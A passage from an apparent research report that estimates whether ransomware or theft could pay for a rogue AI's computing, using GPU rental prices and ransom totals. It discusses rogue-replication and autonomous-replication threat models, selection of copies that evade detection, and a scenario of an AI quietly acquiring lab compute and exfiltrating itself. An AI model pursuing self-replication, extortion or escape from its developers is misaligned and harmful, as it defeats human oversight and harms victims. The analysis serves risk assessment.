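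Large renters are also attracting more scrutiny, at least where providers suspect a link to China. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, and it requires new Southeast Asian partners to use its tracking software. A rack of B300s reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China, more than four times the price of about $600,000 elsewhere. If an AI had to pay a similar premium to rent from providers that didn't vet their customers, the entire ransomware trade's income would cover only about 3,100 B300s. However, The Business Times reports that Asian data centers had lost Chinese customers and were urgently looking for new ones in November, and some might have been less careful about whom they accepted.

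The amount of computing that a ransom buys can change quickly. A year earlier, B300s cost $4.55 an hour, and $900 million would have rented about 22,600 of them, compared with 14,300 now. Phillips (2026) notes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents and AI token prices moved in opposite directions during the year. Buying tokens from an AI company may therefore have become a better bargain than renting chips. But an AI actor would then depend on an account that the company could close, as Anthropic closed the account of the criminal who used Claude for extortion.

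### Rogue replication and the place of illicit income

Researchers considered crime as a source of funding for AI systems well before any AI agent had written a ransom note. In one such threat model, which METR calls rogue replication, AI agents that nobody controls earn money and spend it on computing power to run more copies of themselves. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which METR published under its earlier name, ARC Evals, includes the same steps in its definition of a capability called autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has this capability if it can make money, "for example through freelance work or cybercrime", turn money into computing power, and install and improve itself on new machines.

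The definition doesn't require the system to be able to escape from its developer. The paper leaves this requirement out on purpose, to also limit the risk from stolen or leaked weights. A system could therefore meet the definition without being an AI actor, for instance if criminals stole it and told it to earn money for them.

The ransomware record supports the first step for modest amounts. Human groups with a handful of members earn enough to rent a few servers many times over, and AI agents have carried out much of the technical work for such groups. The record gives less support to the idea that a growing population of copies could keep paying for its own growth. Suppose that all the copies live on extortion, that they can collect at most R a year between them, and that each server costs c to run. The population can then support no more than

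R ÷ c

servers. With c at $192,000, the entire world's ransom income would support about 4,700 servers of eight H100s each, and a tenth of it would support 470.

Human gangs may already have reached a similar limit, since income per group seems to have fallen as the number of groups grew. Copies of an AI could avoid some of this decline by coordinating their attacks instead of competing for the same victims, but coordination would not give victims more reason to pay.

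*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, adds an evolutionary argument to the model. Copies that make money more efficiently or evade detection better would outcompete the rest. If extortion income were limited, this selection would probably favor copies that found another way to earn. The survey also warns that shutting down servers would no longer work once an AI could copy itself reliably. However, LockBit survived the loss of its servers but earned far less afterwards, so an AI that survived a shutdown might not keep its income.

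Another assumption is that an AI that obtains cryptocurrency has in effect obtained everything it needs. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is "virtually indistinguishable" from acquiring resources in general, because cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services. The paper adds that some self-replication tests already check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

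Ransomware gangs can easily set up a wallet and receive coins, but they worry about spending them. The argument that an AI can use cryptocurrency because it can set up a wallet is therefore too strong for ransoms, though it is sound for coins that don't come from crime. The difference between the two may be small when an AI needs only enough to rent one server.

Several threat models do not depend on extortion. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI working inside a laboratory obtains extra computing through requests that look legitimate, copies itself to outside servers, and later pays for more computing with bug bounties, which companies offer for reports of security flaws. The AI would pay nothing for the computing it obtained inside the laboratory. It also wouldn't face the distrust that limits ransoms, because a company that pays a bounty gets something it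 wants and can check.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that blackmails its opponents and copies the methods of North Korea, which has taken billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. Theft seems more promising than extortion as a source of income. North Korean hackers stole roughly $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, more than twice what all ransomware groups received, and a thief doesn't need the victim to agree to pay. A low ceiling on ransoms would therefore not by itself keep an AI's illegal income low.

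### What the disagreement turns on

Whether the same ceiling would limit an AI depends mostly on what keeps revenue down now. If the main limit is victims' ability to recover without paying, an AI attacker would face the same backups, and more attacks or better negotiation would change little. If the main limit is a shortage of skilled attackers since police broke up the largest groups, a sufficiently capable AI would supply the missing skill. The payment records fit a loss of skilled groups better in 2024 and victims' refusal to pay better in 2025, so they do not establish which limit matters more.

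A clearer test would come as human gangs adopt AI agents. If the gangs' skill is the limit, those that use agents well should begin to collect larger ransoms, not just claim more victims. The known cases, such as Aur0ra's, are too few to show whether this is happening.

The two positions also differ over whether victims would believe an AI. Attackers can already easily show that they will carry out a threat, since they can publish some of the files. But victims doubt that an attacker will stop after being paid, and an AI's skill at other tasks wouldn't help it prove that it would stop.

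But victims can believe a false promise, as many did with LockBit. If an AI gained a similar reputation, victims would expect to lose less after paying, and more of them would pay until somebody discovered a broken promise. The ceiling would then depend on how well investigators could find out what data the AI had kept.

How much an AI could earn before the ceiling took effect may depend on how quickly defenders responded. Past responses have mostly been slow. Insurers tightened their terms only after about two years of rapidly rising claims, and the payment rate among Coveware's clients took three years to fall by almost half.

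Attackers can change much faster. JadePuffer's operator returned within weeks with ransomware that kept a recoverable key. A single success can also bring in a lot of money before victims, insurers and governments respond. The $75 million that Dark Angels received from one company in 2024 would rent about 3,100 H100s for a year at the October price, far more than an AI would need to keep itself running in the meantime.
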